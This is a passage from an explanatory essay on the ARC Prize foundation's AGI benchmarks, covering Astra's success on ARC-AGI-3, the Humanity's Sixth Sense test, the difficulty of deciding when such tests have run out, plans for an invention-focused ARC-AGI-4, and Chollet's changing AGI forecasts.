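Kamradt had praised the foundation's claim for being falsifiable, and by September its premise, that AI could not do these problems, was false, at least when a model could use its maker's memory features. This removed that support for the conclusion but did not mean that AGI existed. The foundation's wording also became weaker. In April ARC Prize had said that AGI did not exist, but in September it only declined to claim that Astra was AGI. To repeat the April claim with the same confidence, it would need another task that people can do and the best models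 cannot.

Other researchers soon supplied one. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 476*, the start-ups Elorian and Scale AI released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test with 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly. One question asks whether a bookcase has room for more books. Another shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains bear the plough's drag. People got 93.1% right on the first try, while Astra, the best AI system tested, got 53.6%.

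By Chollet's criterion, that is enough to show that Astra was not AGI. It is less decisive under the foundation's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, because the questions test what a model already understands about everyday scenes. Some of the errors also came more from poor perception than from poor reasoning. In about a fifth of the failures the AI systems missed the detail that decided the answer, and in another fifth they misidentified an object, a person or a role. Clark was also more interested in how well general models did at tasks that many people had expected to require a different kind of AI.

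### How anyone would know that the tests had run out

Chollet's criterion does not name an event that would make him say AGI has arrived. It requires that no task exist that is easy for people but hard for AI, and nobody can observe that. Observers could at most see that capable people had tried for a long time to devise such a task and failed. They might have failed because AI can learn everything or because they ran out of ideas, time or money.

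ARC-AGI-3 was hard enough to make that the foundation could easily fail to produce a later version because its developers were exhausted, rather than because AI had caught up. Kamradt said the foundation had to hire eleven game developers. According to the technical report, they tested 414 candidate games on members of the public to arrive at a set of 135, and thinking of new games was often harder than building them. If no new version appeared, outsiders would have trouble telling which explanation was correct.

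By Chollet's criterion, AGI has arrived when it is impossible to make tasks on which people are clearly ahead of the best models. A gap between releases does not show this. A model beat ARC-AGI-3 after a little over five months, and the foundation has lately released about one version a year. From September 2026 until the next release, it therefore has no test on which people are clearly ahead of the best models when those models use their own memory features. If that gap met the criterion, AGI would have arrived in September and would no longer exist once ARC-AGI-4 came out.

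Statistics could help in principle. Suppose testers picked 300 tasks at random from everything ordinary people can learn, and an AI learned all of them as efficiently as people do. The testers could then be 95% confident that the AI would fail at no more than about 1% of such tasks, because an AI with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

Picking tasks at random is difficult because nobody has a list of everything people can learn. Designers pick from the tasks they can think of, build and score. The 135 games come from one studio and share a format, so passing all of them is much less informative than passing 135 tasks from all over human life.

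Someone also has to decide which tasks count. If riding a bicycle counts, a model without a body can never be AGI. The foundation's definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which seems to include riding a bicycle, but the foundation leaves physical skill out of its tests and tries to keep perception easy. Chollet touched on this mismatch on launch day when he joked about sending robots to the testing centre. The foundation could limit the definition to skills that software can exercise, or accept that software alone will never qualify. Until it chooses, two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the tests had run out.

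A rule fixed in advance would make the criterion easier to use. For example, the foundation could offer a large prize for any task that most ordinary people learn within two hours but that a general-purpose model, with no special preparation, does not. Outsiders would then search for such tasks too, which would reduce the risk of declaring AGI only because one team had run out of ideas. If serious teams tried for two years and nobody won, Chollet would have a good reason to say AGI had arrived, and critics would know beforehand what he would count as evidence. The foundation set no such rule in its post on Astra or on the page that defines AGI.

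It has named one condition that a model could meet on a particular day, which is solving ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. No model had done so by December. If one did, there would be one less reason to deny that it was AGI, but it would still have passed only one test.

### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation intends its next test to measure something closer to invention. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means that each improved AI system helps to build the next. Paktechstan reported from the ARC Prize results that by December the foundation was developing ARC-AGI-4 and aiming to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The target was now the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger likewise describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended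 innovation.

The foundation was already considering this subject before it had to give up the previous one. In the spring, the technical report had listed "paradigm-shifting innovation" among the things machines could not do. The 2026 proofs probably made the subject more pressing. If AI can work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, as the foundation said in December, finding the right problem or concept is an obvious place to look for what AI still can't do.

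Invention will be hard to test in this series. At least two members of the public had to be able to finish every ARC-AGI-3 game, which allowed the foundation to say that AI lacked something ordinary people have. Few people have ever had an idea that was new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such ideas, most people will fail too, and a low AI score will show only that the model lacks a rare ability. The problem is worse for recursive self-improvement, since hardly anyone knows how to improve an AI model.

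The foundation could ask for smaller inventions instead. A player might have to invent a tool, or a way of describing a situation, that is new to them but that most people can come up with. This would keep the comparison with ordinary people fair. But a good result would then be evidence of everyday inventiveness, and would not show whether the model could produce a scientific revolution.

The other obstacle is scoring, because a new idea has no equivalent of a game's winning state for software to recognise. Human judges could rate the ideas, but they would be slow and inconsistent. Alternatively, the designers could build puzzles that can be solved only with a particular unfamiliar concept, and have a computer check the solutions. The designers would have to know the concept already, so such puzzles could test whether a model can rediscover an idea, but not whether it can come up with one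 that is new to the designers.

If the foundation solves these problems, passing ARC-AGI-4 could be better evidence of AGI than passing ARC-AGI-3, because invention might be harder for narrow systems to imitate. Chollet did not expect ARC-AGI-4 to be the last test before AGI.

### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet has made forecasts about AGI and about his own tests, and they are easy to confuse.

| Date of forecast | What he predicted | What had happened by December 2026 |
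|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A language model was unlikely to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | The o3 preview reached 87.5% in six months, with enormous computing power |
| Before August 2025 | AGI in about ten years | — |
| August 2025 | AGI in about five years | — |
| February 2026 | Models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" | Astra did so in September, with the adapter |
| March 2026 | AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7 | — |
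| September 2026 | AGI sooner than he had previously expected | — |

Chollet's August 2025 forecast put AGI at 2030, and his March 2026 forecast was roughly the same. Between the two, the foundation finished ARC-AGI-3 and found that the best models scored below 1%. Those scores evidently did not make Chollet think AGI was further away, which makes sense if he expected models to fail at first on a test designed to be hard for them.

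The date and the version number in Chollet's March forecast are also consistent, and may be two ways of giving the same date. If ARC-AGI-4 comes out in early 2027 and the foundation keeps to one version a year, the sixth version will appear in early 2029 and the seventh in early 2030.

After Astra, Chollet said progress had been "twice as fast" as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast closer, according to a 5 September report in Pixel Magazine, a Portuguese outlet summarising an article in The Decoder. The report gave no new date.

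"Twice as fast" probably refers to how long ARC-AGI-3 lasted. In intenex's thread on Hacker News, the commenter z7 quoted a February post in which Chollet expected saturation in about one year. Another commenter, abixb, quoted a later remark, apparently also Chollet's, in which he recalled giving the same answer when the test came out. Astra's result came a little over five months after the release, about half the year he had allowed. If this reading is right, he was comparing one test with one forecast, not measuring the pace of AI in general. abixb objected to treating an offhand comment as a precise gauge of how fast AI was speeding up.

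How far Chollet should move his date for AGI depends on what else he thinks has sped up. If ARC-AGI-3 was solved half a year early but the remaining steps take as long as before, AGI also comes about half a year early. If all the remaining steps take half as long, the three or four years left before 2030 shrink to less than two, and AGI arrives in 2028. These figures are illustrations, because the report gives neither Chollet's new date nor his reasoning.

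When Chollet predicted AGI around 2030, he already expected models to beat the test within about a year, so his forecast must have allowed for a near-perfect score several years before AGI. Only the speed surprised him, and he revised his forecast because he took it as a reason to expect AGI sooner, not as AGI's arrival.

In the February post, Chollet had also warned that "numbers will go up fast" if the big labs targeted ARC-AGI-3 as he believed they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. A rise that came from targeting would be poor grounds for an earlier date. Since he moved the date anyway, he presumably thought a good part of Astra's gain was real.

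AI has now twice done well on one of Chollet's tests sooner than he expected, although he regarded o3 as a different kind of system from the language models he had been asked about in 2024. He might also be underestimating how fast AGI is approaching. But he may have been wrong both times because his tests take less general intelligence to beat than he expects when he designs them. In that case, how quickly AI beat ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about the test than about when AGI will come.
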